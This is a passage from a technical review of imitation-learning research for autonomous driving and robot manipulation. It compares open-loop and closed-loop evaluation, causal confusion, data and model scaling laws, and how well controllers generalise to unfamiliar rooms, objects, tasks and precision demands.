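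The correlation between steering error and driving success was only 0.39 in absolute value, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Steering error therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in success (0.39 squared). The researchers had first dropped the half of the results with the largest errors, and narrowing the range usually weakens a correlation. The low figure is still the relevant one for choosing a controller, because people normally choose among good candidates.

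Two of the networks had similar average prediction errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made a large but brief error at a turn in the recordings. At ten frames a second, a one-second mistake affects 10 of the 36,000 frames in an hour, so it hardly changes the average.

Adding views from two side cameras, angled 30 degrees to the left and right, raised the correlation between open-loop error and driving performance to 0.77. These views resemble the forward view from a car that is pointing off course, so they test the response to small departures from the expert's path, which is important in the proofs. With the front camera alone, the correlation rose to 0.64 when the error measure counted the frames in which the steering was wrong by more than a set fraction of the expert's angle.

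That improvement partly disappeared in harder driving. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of a more modern controller on 36 CARLA routes with traffic, averaging 1.5 kilometres. Their driving score was the share of the route completed, reduced for collisions and other infractions. The fraction-based measure had a correlation of 0.56 with this score. Another measure, which checks only whether the controller steers left, right or straight, had a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.65 in the 2018 experiments.

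Aich and colleagues predicted driving performance better by giving more weight to errors on frames where the network was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network several times on the same frame, each time with a random part of it switched off, and measured how much its outputs varied. The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, or 0.80 when they measured uncertainty by the disagreement between separately trained networks instead. The method did less well on a remote-controlled car that drove longer routes outdoors, where ordinary action error tracked the driving score more closely.

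### The car that stays stopped

More demonstrations can also make a controller worse. In 2019 Codevilla and colleagues trained controllers to imitate an expert driver in CARLA, using 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of recordings, all from one town. The controllers trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions, especially in dense traffic and in places or weather they had not seen. The extra hours added little variety, and the researchers noticed that the controllers reacted better to car models and colours that were common in the data.

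As the data grew, the car more often failed to move again after stopping, perhaps at a red light. The controller received a camera image and the car's current speed, and in the recordings a stopped car was nearly always still stopped a moment later.

Suppose an expert waits at a light for 20 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second, and pulls away in the last of the 200 frames. A controller that ignores the light and stays put whenever its speed is zero matches the expert in 199 frames, for an open-loop score of 99.5%. When it drives, it never leaves the light, because staying put keeps its speed at zero. The rule would fit another thousand recordings of the same kind equally well, so training on them would not correct it.

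Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this problem causal confusion. The controller relies on something that accompanies the expert's action, here low speed, instead of its cause, the red light. The recordings don't show which is the cause if the two nearly always occur together. The controller described earlier that repeats its own previous braking makes the same kind of mistake.

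Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed. This encouraged the network to pick up visual cues such as traffic lights and free space ahead, so it depended less on the speed reading. Success rates in the new town and weather rose substantially, but some cars still stayed stopped.

The improved controller's measured gap also depended on traffic. On empty streets, moving to the new town and weather lowered its success rate from 97% to 90%, so it retained 93% of its original rate. In dense traffic, the rate fell from 42% to 24%, a retention of 57%.

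In the same experiments, the researchers trained one controller 12 times, changing only the random seed, and its success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42%. Starting from a network pretrained on photographs reduced this variation only to 38%. Researchers who train one controller at each dataset size could therefore mistake chance variation for a trend or plateau in driving performance.

### NVIDIA's study of 8,192 hours

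*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, which NVIDIA collected in more than ten countries. The ten training datasets doubled in size from 16 hours to 8,192. The controller took in a front camera image, the car's current motion and a command, such as to make an upcoming turn, and output the car's path for the next three seconds.

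They also kept the test roads out of the training data. They divided the map into cells about 50 metres across, linked any two drives that passed through the same cell, and assigned each linked group as a whole to training, validation or testing. The open-loop test therefore included one kind of external shift, new places, but still no self-induced shift.

Their main open-loop measure was the distance between the predicted and actual positions after three seconds. With the smaller of two networks, which had 18.4 million parameters, this error was 0.936 metres after training on 4,096 hours and 0.912 metres after 8,192. Scaled so that the error at 16 hours equals 1, the fitted curve is

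error = 1.358 × hours^(−0.396) + 0.543

At 8,192 hours the first term is only 0.038, so the floor makes up about 93% of the remaining error. If the curve is right, unlimited data of the same kind would improve this network's predictions by less than 7%. That is why the cost of further gains rises so steeply:

| Further reduction in error | Additional driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
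| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

Even these figures may be too low. When Naumann and colleagues fitted the curve only to results up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach the error that actually took 8,192 hours.

Using a larger network helped much more than adding data. A network with 31.5 million parameters matched the smaller network's best result with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less, and needed only about 1,800 hours to do so for lane changes. The estimates in the table therefore apply to the smaller network and are a poor guide to how much a larger one would gain from more data.

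The team then tested controllers of both sizes in NVIDIA's driving simulator, where a conventional program turned the predicted paths into steering and speed. In two highway scenarios with little traffic, they measured how far the car went, on average, before it left the drivable area. The distance increased with more training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around 1 kilometre, or about 36 seconds of driving at 100 kilometres an hour.

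Between 256 and 8,192 hours, the fitted open-loop error of the smaller network fell by another 16%. That is a modest improvement for 32 times the data, and two scenarios might be too few to reveal a small benefit to driving. Still, the roads were easy and the controller could not stay on them for a minute, a problem that better predictions were not fixing. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to self-induced shift and suggest adding recovery data, as DAgger does, but they did not try it.

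### A similar split at Li Auto

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a milder version of the same split. They worked with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and trained on 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations. The largest set was about 30,000 hours long. Their controller used seven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

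The open-loop error, averaged over the predicted path, followed a power law with an exponent of −0.188, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about 12%. For the closed-loop test, the team reconstructed 100 recorded scenes in 3D so that the simulator could redraw the camera views as the car moved. As the data grew, navigation and efficiency scores rose steadily, and scores for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly. Safety and comfort scores improved quickly at first, then more slowly from somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

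Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the open-loop and closed-loop tests used different scenes, so some of the difference in results may come from the scenes. They explain the safety scores by saying that once the controller drives reasonably well, small errors in the path stop mattering in most situations, and the remaining danger comes from situations that are rare in the data.

They tested part of this idea by changing the mix of data while keeping the total fixed. For one difficult type of lane change, they raised the number of examples from 4,972 to 21,836, and the prediction error there fell by 33%. According to their overall power law, getting the same reduction by collecting more of everything would take about eight times as much data. However, they measured only open-loop error here and did not report whether the car drove more safely.

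Another of their experiments is relevant to external shift. They removed two types of situation from training: steering round an obstacle at highway speed, and queueing to make a turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the controller's predictions were clearly worse in these situations than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, most of that difference was gone, and predictions for the highway obstacles were even better than in the comparison situations. The controller had apparently combined fast driving with slow manoeuvres round obstacles, which it had learnt separately. More data therefore narrowed an open-loop gap between familiar and unfamiliar situations, even though the closed-loop safety gains were slowing.

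### Waymo's 84 models

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Its models received the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights from a separate perception system, instead of processing camera images themselves. From five seconds of history, they predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. They chose each movement from a fixed set of motion tokens, one step at a time, much as a language model chooses the next word.

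The team trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. For each of seven compute budgets, they compared smaller models trained for longer with larger models trained for less time, then estimated which size gave the lowest error. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.63, and the best number of training examples grew as compute to the power 0.44. With ten times the compute, the best model would therefore have about 4.3 times as many parameters and train on about 2.8 times as many examples. With this balance, prediction error fell toward a floor as a power law in compute.

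The researchers turned these models into controllers by briefly training each one to follow a planned route. Each model then drove in simulated 30-second scenarios, making ten decisions a second. Some other road users replayed recorded movements, while others could react to the car.

At every decision, the model generated 128 possible paths. The software gave each path *i* the score

average distance from the other paths − α × (progress of path *i* − average progress)

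and picked the path with the lowest score. It followed that path for a tenth of a second before repeating the process. The first term favours paths that most of the others resemble, and the second favours getting further along the route. The researchers adjusted α for each model so that all of them drove about equally assertively. Otherwise a timid model might have seemed safer merely because it hung back.

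A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if its progress along the route differed significantly from the human driver's. The number of failures fell as training compute grew, roughly following a power law with a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, but caution that their range of compute was too narrow to establish a power law for driving.

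They suggest that earlier studies found a weak link because they compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives. That may well explain the 2018 correlations. Open-loop error can be a good guide to how well one design drives as it grows, even if it is a poor way to choose between different designs. But this explanation doesn't fit the NVIDIA or Li Auto results, because both teams kept their basic design fixed while adding data. Baniodeh and colleagues describe the Li Auto study as finding a power law in closed-loop tests too, but the revised paper by Zheng and colleagues reports that the study did not find one.

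### A plateau without camera images

Waymo's use of processed features seems an obvious explanation, because a controller that receives the exact positions of other cars doesn't have to recognise them in unfamiliar images. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, provide a useful check. They trained a cloned controller on similar features, taken from Waymo's public dataset, with between 100 and 80,000 recorded scenes of nine seconds each. It then drove in scenes from outside the training set:

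| Training scenes | Left the road | Hit a vehicle | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% | 18% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 7% | 62% |
| 20,000 | 8% | 6% | 71% |
| 80,000 | 7% | 7% | 59% |

Driving performance improved greatly at first but levelled off near 20,000 scenes, so processed features are not enough to keep closed-loop performance improving. The later drop in goals reached is hard to interpret because results varied considerably between training runs at some dataset sizes.

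The controller trained on 80,000 scenes did no better in those scenes than in new ones. It left the road in 6.6% of the training scenes and 6.5% of the new ones, and the collision rates were also nearly equal, so unfamiliar places or traffic can hardly explain the failures. More likely causes are self-induced shift, a network that is too small, or errors in the action labels, which the team had to infer from recorded movements.

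A reinforcement-learning controller with 1.2 million parameters drove much better than the cloned controller, which had 1.4 million, so network size is a less likely cause of the cloned controller's worse driving. The reinforcement-learning controller used at most 10,000 scenes. It reached its goal 99% of the time, left the road in 3.4% of scenes and hit a vehicle in 2.3%. It had practised driving from the situations its own mistakes created. The comparison isn't clean, because it also trained in the simulator used for the test and learned from rewards instead of imitating people.

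Jeon and colleagues also examined what the controllers had learned about other vehicles. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a network's internal activity where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. With more data, the controllers got better at ignoring distant vehicles. But the cloned controller's internal signal became clearly concentrated on the area close to the car only in the last second before a collision, which is usually too late to avoid it.

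When the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should make driving easier, both the cloned and the reinforcement-learning controllers left the road more often. The controllers had apparently learned to use traffic as a cue for where to drive, which looks like another case of causal confusion. Unlike the stopping problem in CARLA, this problem became less severe with more data, possibly because some of the added scenes contained little traffic. In CARLA, more recordings of cars waiting at lights only strengthen the link between being stopped and staying stopped.

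### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The four scaling studies differed in several ways at once:

| Study | Input | Output used for driving | What grew | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | Camera image | One continuous path | Data, with two network sizes | Level after 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | Cameras and lidar | Highest-scoring of several paths | Data | Safety gains slow after 200,000–700,000 demonstrations |
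| Baniodeh and colleagues | Processed features | One of 128 sampled paths, built from tokens | Model size and data together | Failures keep falling |
| Jeon and colleagues (cloning) | Processed features | Continuous actions | Data | Level after about 20,000 scenes |

NVIDIA's controllers trained on real roads and drove on computer-generated ones, so Naumann and colleagues tested whether the difference in images caused the plateau. They altered the training images to look more like the simulator's, and the plateau remained. The other studies also provide evidence against image differences as a general explanation. Li Auto's simulator redrew real scenes and the probing study's simulator used no images, yet both studies found diminishing returns. Differences in how a simulated car responds to steering could still have contributed to NVIDIA's plateau, but nobody has tested that.

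Waymo's scenarios might have been too short to reveal errors that build up slowly. But NVIDIA's controllers failed so often that 30 seconds would have been long enough to reveal the problem. If a car travels at 100 kilometres an hour and leaves the road once per kilometre on average, with a constant risk, 57% of 30-second runs will contain a failure. Progress also levelled off in the probing study, whose scenes lasted only nine seconds. Scenario length could matter more for a good controller whose errors take minutes to accumulate.

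Waymo increased model size as well as data, over a 130-fold range, while the other teams mostly added data to a network of fixed size. Naumann and colleagues tried a larger image network and wider layers in the part that plans the path, but neither increased the distance between failures. This result makes a simple shortage of parameters a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out, because both changes were small compared with Waymo's.

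There is less evidence about the form of the output. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that motion tokens limit compounding errors by leaving out some of the fine detail that a continuous prediction can get slightly wrong. That is plausible, although the proofs showed that rounding also has risks. Testing it would require training two controllers that differ only in whether they output tokens or continuous values, and none of these teams did that.

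Choosing among 128 paths could make a larger difference. Suppose 5% of the paths a model generates would take the car off the road. A controller that picked one path at random for each of 300 decisions would begin about 15 such manoeuvres in a run, but one that picked a path close to most of the others would almost never begin any. Larger models might then improve closed-loop results partly because their samples cluster more reliably around a good path. Baniodeh and colleagues varied the number of samples from 8 to 1,024 and found that more samples improved open-loop scores, with diminishing returns. They did not report how the controllers drove with only one sample. The Li Auto controller also chose among several paths, using the network's confidence in each, and its safety gains still slowed.

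The definition of failure may matter most. Two of Waymo's three conditions compare the car's progress with that of the human driver, so a model that predicts human driving more accurately should do better on them almost automatically. The Li Auto scores that rose most steadily, navigation and efficiency, also depend closely on following the right path, while gains in the safety score slowed. If most of Waymo's failures were differences in progress rather than collisions, the two studies might agree more than they seem to. Baniodeh and colleagues reported only the combined number. A separate count of collisions at each level of compute would show whether the larger models were safer or only closer to the human driver's pace.

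## Robot trials in unfamiliar rooms and with unfamiliar objects

Most closed-loop driving tests take place in simulation because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. A robot arm's mistakes are usually minor, such as dropping a cup, so researchers can run thousands of physical trials. These trials mainly test external shift by using rooms or objects that were absent from the robot's training data. The proofs about compounding errors do not cover this kind of shift. Recording demonstrations in more places has helped far more than recording more demonstrations in the same places, but the leading controllers of 2026 still fail noticeably more often on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones.

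### Thirty-two rooms and thirty-two objects

The first careful measurement came from Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 physical trials. Each controller learned a single task by behaviour cloning. In one task, a robot arm picks up a capped drink bottle, tips it over a mug and stands it on a red coaster. In another, it picks up a computer mouse and sets it facing forward on a mouse pad.

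People recorded the demonstrations using a hand-held gripper with a camera, so they could work in ordinary rooms without bringing a robot. They started each demonstration from a different height and angle, because otherwise the controllers became too sensitive to the gripper's starting position. These varied starts probably also supplied some of the off-course examples required by the proofs.

The team collected three sets of data for each task: 32 objects in one room, one object in 32 rooms, and 32 rooms with a different object in each. They recorded about 120 demonstrations per object, room or room-object pair. From each set they trained 21 controllers, using between 1 and 32 of the objects, rooms or pairs and varying the share of the demonstrations used. They tested every controller only on objects or in rooms that were not in its training data.

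A tester gave each step of the task up to 3 points, and the score is the points earned divided by the points possible, so 1 is perfect. The tester didn't know which controller was running. All 21 controllers started from the same object positions and were run in shuffled order.

With 8 training objects, the controllers scored above 0.8 on new objects in both tasks, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. New rooms were harder, and each added room raised the score less than an added object did. The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of training objects, rooms or object-room pairs. Training in more rooms still improved scores in new rooms when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

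Extra demonstrations with the same rooms and objects soon stopped helping. The score levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 room-object pairs, 800 with 16, and 1,600 with 32, or about 50 per pair. In another dataset, with four objects in each of 16 rooms, the score levelled off at 800 of the 6,400 demonstrations. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend recording about 50 demonstrations with one object in a room, then moving to a new room with a new object.

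They tested this advice on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. Across all four tasks, the controllers succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials in new rooms with new objects. Success rates varied between rooms, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for pouring, but each room had so few trials that chance could explain much of the variation.

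These success rates are high for such a small effort, but they don't measure the gap between training and deployment. The team never tested a controller in a familiar room with a familiar object, so nobody knows how much better it would have done there.

### What a score of 0.99 would take

For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 room-object pairs. Their law has the form

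1 − score = β × (number of pairs)^α

where α is negative. Two points are enough to estimate it. The controller for this task scored 0.933 with 32 pairs, a shortfall of 0.067, and the prediction is a shortfall of 0.01 with 1,191 pairs. This gives

α ≈ log(0.01 / 0.067) / log(1,191 / 32) ≈ −0.53

The team's own fitted value may differ slightly, because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through any one measurement. If α is −0.53, doubling the number of pairs removes about 31% of the shortfall, and halving the shortfall takes 3.7 times as many pairs.

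At 50 demonstrations per pair, 1,191 pairs would require about 60,000 demonstrations of one simple task, more than the whole study collected. Four people who recorded 64 pairs in an afternoon would need about 19 afternoons, plus the time to find 1,191 different mice and rooms, which would be feasible for a company.

The prediction is less certain than the cost, because it extends the line to 37 times as many pairs as anyone tested. The law also has no minimum shortfall. Lin and colleagues left one out because six data points are too few to fit a third parameter, and they note that the hand-held gripper introduces small errors into the demonstrations. If these errors or anything else kept the shortfall at 0.01 or more, no number of pairs would bring the score above 0.99. The error curve in NVIDIA's driving study did have a minimum above zero.

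### A larger network for images

On the pouring task, Lin and colleagues also varied the sizes of their controller's two parts, one that processes camera images and one that generates the arm's movements.

| Size | Score when the image network varies | Score when the action network varies |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Large | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Only the image network benefited from being larger, perhaps because a new room changes what the camera sees much more than it changes how to tip a bottle. The team suspects the small action network could already represent the movements in the data.

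Using a large image network was not enough without pretraining. The image networks had all been pretrained on a large collection of photographs before being trained on robot data. When the team instead trained the large network from scratch, it scored 0.03. When they kept the pretrained network fixed, the score was 0.00, so the network also had to adapt to the task.

Open-loop error was again a poor way to choose between designs. A version that adjusted only a small set of added parameters in the image network predicted human actions better than the fully retrained one, with a squared error of 0.0049 against 0.0060, but it scored only 0.72 in physical trials, compared with 0.90. When a single design was trained on more room-object pairs, error and score had a correlation of −0.98, which fits the Waymo team's distinction between comparing designs and scaling a single one. But error wasn't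 a reliable predictor of score even within one design, because the correlation was only −0.73 when the number of objects grew.

### A comparison with robots that knew the rooms

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) compared a robot's performance in unfamiliar rooms with its performance in familiar ones, which the earlier trials had not done. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It controls a two-armed robot on wheels that does household chores, such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed.

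The team trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of distinct samples for each so that only the variety of places changed. They tested these versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were absent from the training data. For comparison, they trained another version on data from the test rooms.

Performance generally rose with the number of training locations. With 104 locations, the robot did about as well as the version trained in the test rooms. For these chores, more varied training locations closed most of the gap caused by unfamiliar rooms. The robot still made mistakes, but training in the test rooms would not have prevented many of them.

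All these versions had first trained on other data, including web images and recordings from other kinds of robot. Without this pretraining, even a controller trained in the test rooms did significantly worse, so data from a hundred homes would not have been enough alone.

In a separate test, people asked the robot to pick up particular objects and put them away. Some objects came from categories in the robot training data, such as a new cup when the data contained other cups, and some came from new categories. The company's web article, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), gives the success rates after the team removed one source of data at a time:

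| Training data | Familiar categories | New categories | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% | 113% |
| No web images and text | 82% | 74% | 90% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% | 73% |
| No data from fixed robots in homes | 57% | 31% | 54% |

Retention above 100% may mean that the new categories were easier to handle, so the changes from row to row are more informative than any single figure. Removing the web data lowered performance by 1 point on familiar categories and 20 points on new ones, but made no clear difference to the household chores. Web images probably help the robot recognise an unfamiliar object by name, which is only part of picking it up. Data from other robots helped with both familiar and new categories, even though those robots had different bodies.

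The team also took the robot to three real homes and ran ten trials of each task. The robot did about as well there as in the mock rooms.

### Blind trials of pretraining

A controller tested in only a few trials can score well by chance. The TRI LBM Team (2025) at Toyota Research Institute warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Its study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, used 1,800 physical trials, 50 for each combination of task, controller and condition.

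The researchers use "large behavior model" to mean a controller pretrained on many tasks. They trained theirs on about 1,700 hours of robot data, including their own data from more than 500 tasks, then finetuned it (trained it further) on one task at a time. They compared it with controllers of the same design trained only on that task.

The controllers ran in random order, and the operators did not know which one was active. They reset each scene by matching the camera view to a reference picture. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them. The team counted a difference between controllers only if it was statistically significant at 95% confidence. With 50 trials each, two controllers that succeed about half the time must differ by roughly 20 percentage points to meet that threshold.

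Simulation allowed 200 trials per combination, and the shift there came from changes to the lighting, textures, backgrounds and camera positions. On 16 tasks that were also in the pretraining data, the finetuned model beat the single-task controller on 3 under familiar conditions and on 10 under shifted ones, and lost on one in each condition. Its average advantage also grew, although both kinds of controller usually did worse after the shift.

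A count of wins can exaggerate this effect, because two controllers that both succeed nearly every time in familiar conditions can't be told apart until a shift makes the task harder. The results are also less clear in the physical trials, where the shift was a different robot station or new objects among clutter. The finetuned model won on two of three tasks under familiar conditions and in two of five comparisons under shift. It was better on average in both conditions, but these numbers don't show that its advantage grew under shift.

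The pretrained model performed less well without finetuning. It did worse than single-task controllers in three of eight physical comparisons, and the other five showed no clear difference. The TRI team suspect that its small language component made it unreliable at following instructions. Pretraining on many tasks was therefore most useful as preparation for learning a single task. On a breakfast-table task that was new to the model, finetuning on 15% of the demonstrations gave better results than training a controller from scratch on all of them.

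In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the finetuned model never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials under familiar conditions, a failure similar to that of the car that stayed stopped at a red light. Some recordings began with the robot standing still, and the team found elsewhere that such frames made controllers slow to start. Removing these frames improved single-task controllers but, surprisingly, made the pretrained model perform worse.

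The statistics cover variation between trials but not between training runs. The team acknowledge that they tested one trained copy of each controller, so a different random seed might change some results, as it did in the CARLA driving experiments.

### New tasks, and a robot new to laundry

A home robot will also receive requests that nobody demonstrated in training. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested such requests on Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model, which has about 5 billion parameters. They report that it often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and that it succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on known tasks with a robot not used for them in training.

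If the success rate on familiar tasks is 90%, the rate on unfamiliar tasks is 67% to 89% of that, and failures are two to four times as common. But the two sets contain different tasks, so part of the gap could come from a difference in difficulty.

π0.7's most striking result was folding shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. The company had no folding data from these arms and had collected its data mostly on much smaller, lighter two-armed robots. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of trials. It also gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the large arms, although people using the small robots usually tilted the gripper.

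Ten of the company's most experienced operators then tried to fold a shirt by remote control of the large arms. They too knew the small robots but had never folded with the large ones, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. The comparison is a good result for the model, but measuring how much performance the model lost by changing robots would require comparing it with a controller trained to fold on the large arms.

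The robot failed at longer unfamiliar tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, when someone simply asked it to do them. It could cook the sweet potato if a person talked it through each step, with instructions such as "open the air fryer", so its difficulty was evidently more in planning the steps than in carrying them out. The team then used records of this coaching to train a second model to issue the instructions, and the robot did about as well as it had with a person.

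The air fryer may not have been unfamiliar. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that a video in the training data shows another robot opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say for certain which tasks are new, since a dataset this large may contain related skills under other names. They argue that generalisation means recombining known skills, and that whether a skill is new or recombined makes little practical difference to the user.

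A growing dataset can narrow the measured gap either because the controller copes better with new situations or because fewer of the test situations are new. This distinction matters for predicting what more data will do, because in the second case the robot may still fail in situations the dataset doesn't include.

Ai and colleagues also tested the effect of variety by training one model without the 20% of their data with the most varied tasks and another without a random 20%. The model without the varied data did much worse on short new tasks.

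Additional data sometimes helped only when it was better labeled. The team ranked laundry demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. Without labels, adding the lower-ranked demonstrations could make the controller worse. When each recording was labeled for speed, quality and mistakes, performance kept rising as the team added data, because the operator could prompt the trained model for fast, high-quality work.

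### Half a million hours

The robotics company Generalist AI has trained on far more data than any of these teams. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects, about 160 times Toyota's total. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in pretraining, while those with 6 billion kept improving and those with 7 billion did better still.

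Lin and colleagues' small action network was large enough for a few thousand demonstrations of one task. A model that has to learn thousands of activities can plausibly run out of capacity, so the two findings are compatible. However, Generalist measured this effect as error in predicting actions on a task held out of training. That is an open-loop test, and in the driving studies, open-loop scores could differ widely from closed-loop performance.

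The company fits its prediction error after further training on a task with

error = (*D*₀ / *D*)^*b*

where *D* is the number of recorded action sequences in pretraining, and *D*₀ and *b* are constants for the task. The formula has no floor, so it predicts that error will keep approaching zero as data grows. Generalist AI also ran blind trials on real robots, in which more pretraining raised the average success rate after 5.6 hours of training on the tasks. The best results, up to 99%, needed more than 550 hours of task data.

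The same article concludes that quality and diversity matter more than volume. Its published evidence is a comparison of models pretrained on eight different datasets, whose prediction errors on dexterous tasks differ by less than 5%. The comparison doesn't give the size of each dataset, so it supports the conclusion only weakly. The π0.7 experiment is better evidence because it held the amount of data constant.

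For GEN-1, released in April 2026, Generalist AI increased the pretraining data to more than 500,000 hours, all from people wearing recording devices. With about an hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 averaged 99% success at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 had averaged 64%, and a version with no pretraining averaged 19%. The company also improved its training methods and added reinforcement learning, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the rise from 64% to 99%.

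The 99% figure is for tasks the robot had trained on, so it is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in unfamiliar settings. Generalist AI describes the robot recovering from surprises, for example by putting down a washer that had slipped and picking it up again, but gives no success rate for these recoveries. The company also reports that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

In August 2026 Generalist AI tested new tasks more directly with GEN-1.5. According to the company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model can learn a simple, short task from one example without any change to its parameters. The example goes into the model's short-term input, like a sample answer in a chatbot's prompt. Assodigitale's *Generalist AI presenta GEN-1.5, il modello robotico che impara da una dimostrazione* (2026) reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks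 after a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% after brief training on up to five minutes of data. Chip.pl's *Rewolucja w robotyce?* (2026) describes some of the tasks, including unscrewing a jar and taking money from a wallet. In another trial, a robot that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush was also able to sweep with a banana when someone gave it one in place of the brush.

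The headline success rates of these systems are easy to confuse, because the robots had very different amounts of preparation:

| Controller | What was new in the test | Training on the task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Room and object | Demonstrations from 32 rooms | 85–92.5% |
| π0.7 | Task, or robot used for it | None collected on purpose | 60–80% |
| GEN-1 | Nothing specified | About one hour | 99% |
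| GEN-1.5 | Task | One demonstration | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 | Task | Up to five minutes | 83% |

The tasks also differ in difficulty, so readers can't use the table to rank the controllers. The 99% result came from a different kind of test, so a buyer can't assume that a robot will match it in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### When the task needs precision

A factory may have only one room and one type of part, but need the robot to fit that part to within a millimetre. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how much data such precision requires in *The Curse of Precision*. They trained more than 100 cloned controllers in simulation on tasks such as pushing a square peg into a hole, and varied the clearance between peg and hole from 10 millimetres down to 4.

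At each clearance, failures fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, but tighter clearances made the law much flatter. By their fitted exponents, doubling the data removed about 39% of failures at 10 millimetres and only 12% at 4. To reach a fixed success rate, the number of demonstrations *N* followed

log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

Here *P* is the clearance, *m* and *n* are fitted constants, and *c* is the limit that the system cannot reach with any amount of data. The first term doubles each time the distance from the limit halves. If that term multiplies the data requirement by 10 at some distance, the factor is 100 at half that distance and 10,000 at a quarter.

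The limit depends on the equipment and the demonstrations:

| Peg-insertion system | Limit *c* |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2.35 mm |
| Without the camera on the wrist | 3.85 mm |
| With more direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| With less variation in the scene | 1.00 mm |

The standard demonstrations came from a program that made extra alignment movements at the hole. A second program pushed the peg straight in. It succeeded only about half the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres, compared with 98% for the first, but its successful attempts were better training data. Xu and colleagues think the extra movements made it unclear from the camera view what the controller should do next.

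In the last row, unlike in the room experiments, less variety helped. The controller could reach a finer precision when the objects varied only in position than when they also varied in size and angle. Variety prepares a controller for more situations, but it also gives it more to learn, which made the precision target harder to reach here. A household robot needs the variety anyway, but a factory may do better to keep its parts in fixed positions and buy a wrist camera.

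Model size could matter too. In a task that involved rolling a ball to a target, more data barely improved success until the researchers enlarged the action network. Failures then closely followed a power law. These results still need testing on hardware. Each combination of clearance and dataset size had only one training run, and the standard limit of 2.35 millimetres is an extrapolation because it is below the tightest clearance tested.

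### Which kinds of scale narrowed which gaps

Each kind of variety in the training data helped mainly with similar changes at deployment. Recording in more homes narrowed the gap in new homes, web images helped with new categories of object, and varied tasks helped with short new tasks. Beyond about 50 demonstrations in the same place, adding more helped little. Larger models helped when there was more to represent, either in the images or in a very large dataset. None of these approaches has yet enabled a robot to carry out a long unfamiliar task without coaching, and the precision results suggest that tasks with tight tolerances need better sensors and cleaner demonstrations.

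The evidence that performance in unfamiliar conditions rises with scale is much stronger than the evidence that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions shrinks. Lin and colleagues tested only in new rooms or with new objects. The π0.5 team made one comparison with familiar rooms, and the Toyota team varied the amount of pretraining data only under familiar conditions. None of these studies tested the same controllers in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions at every level of scale. Testing six dataset sizes in both conditions, with 50 trials of each combination, would take 600 physical trials per task, far fewer than Lin and colleagues ran.

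## Tests that change one condition at a time

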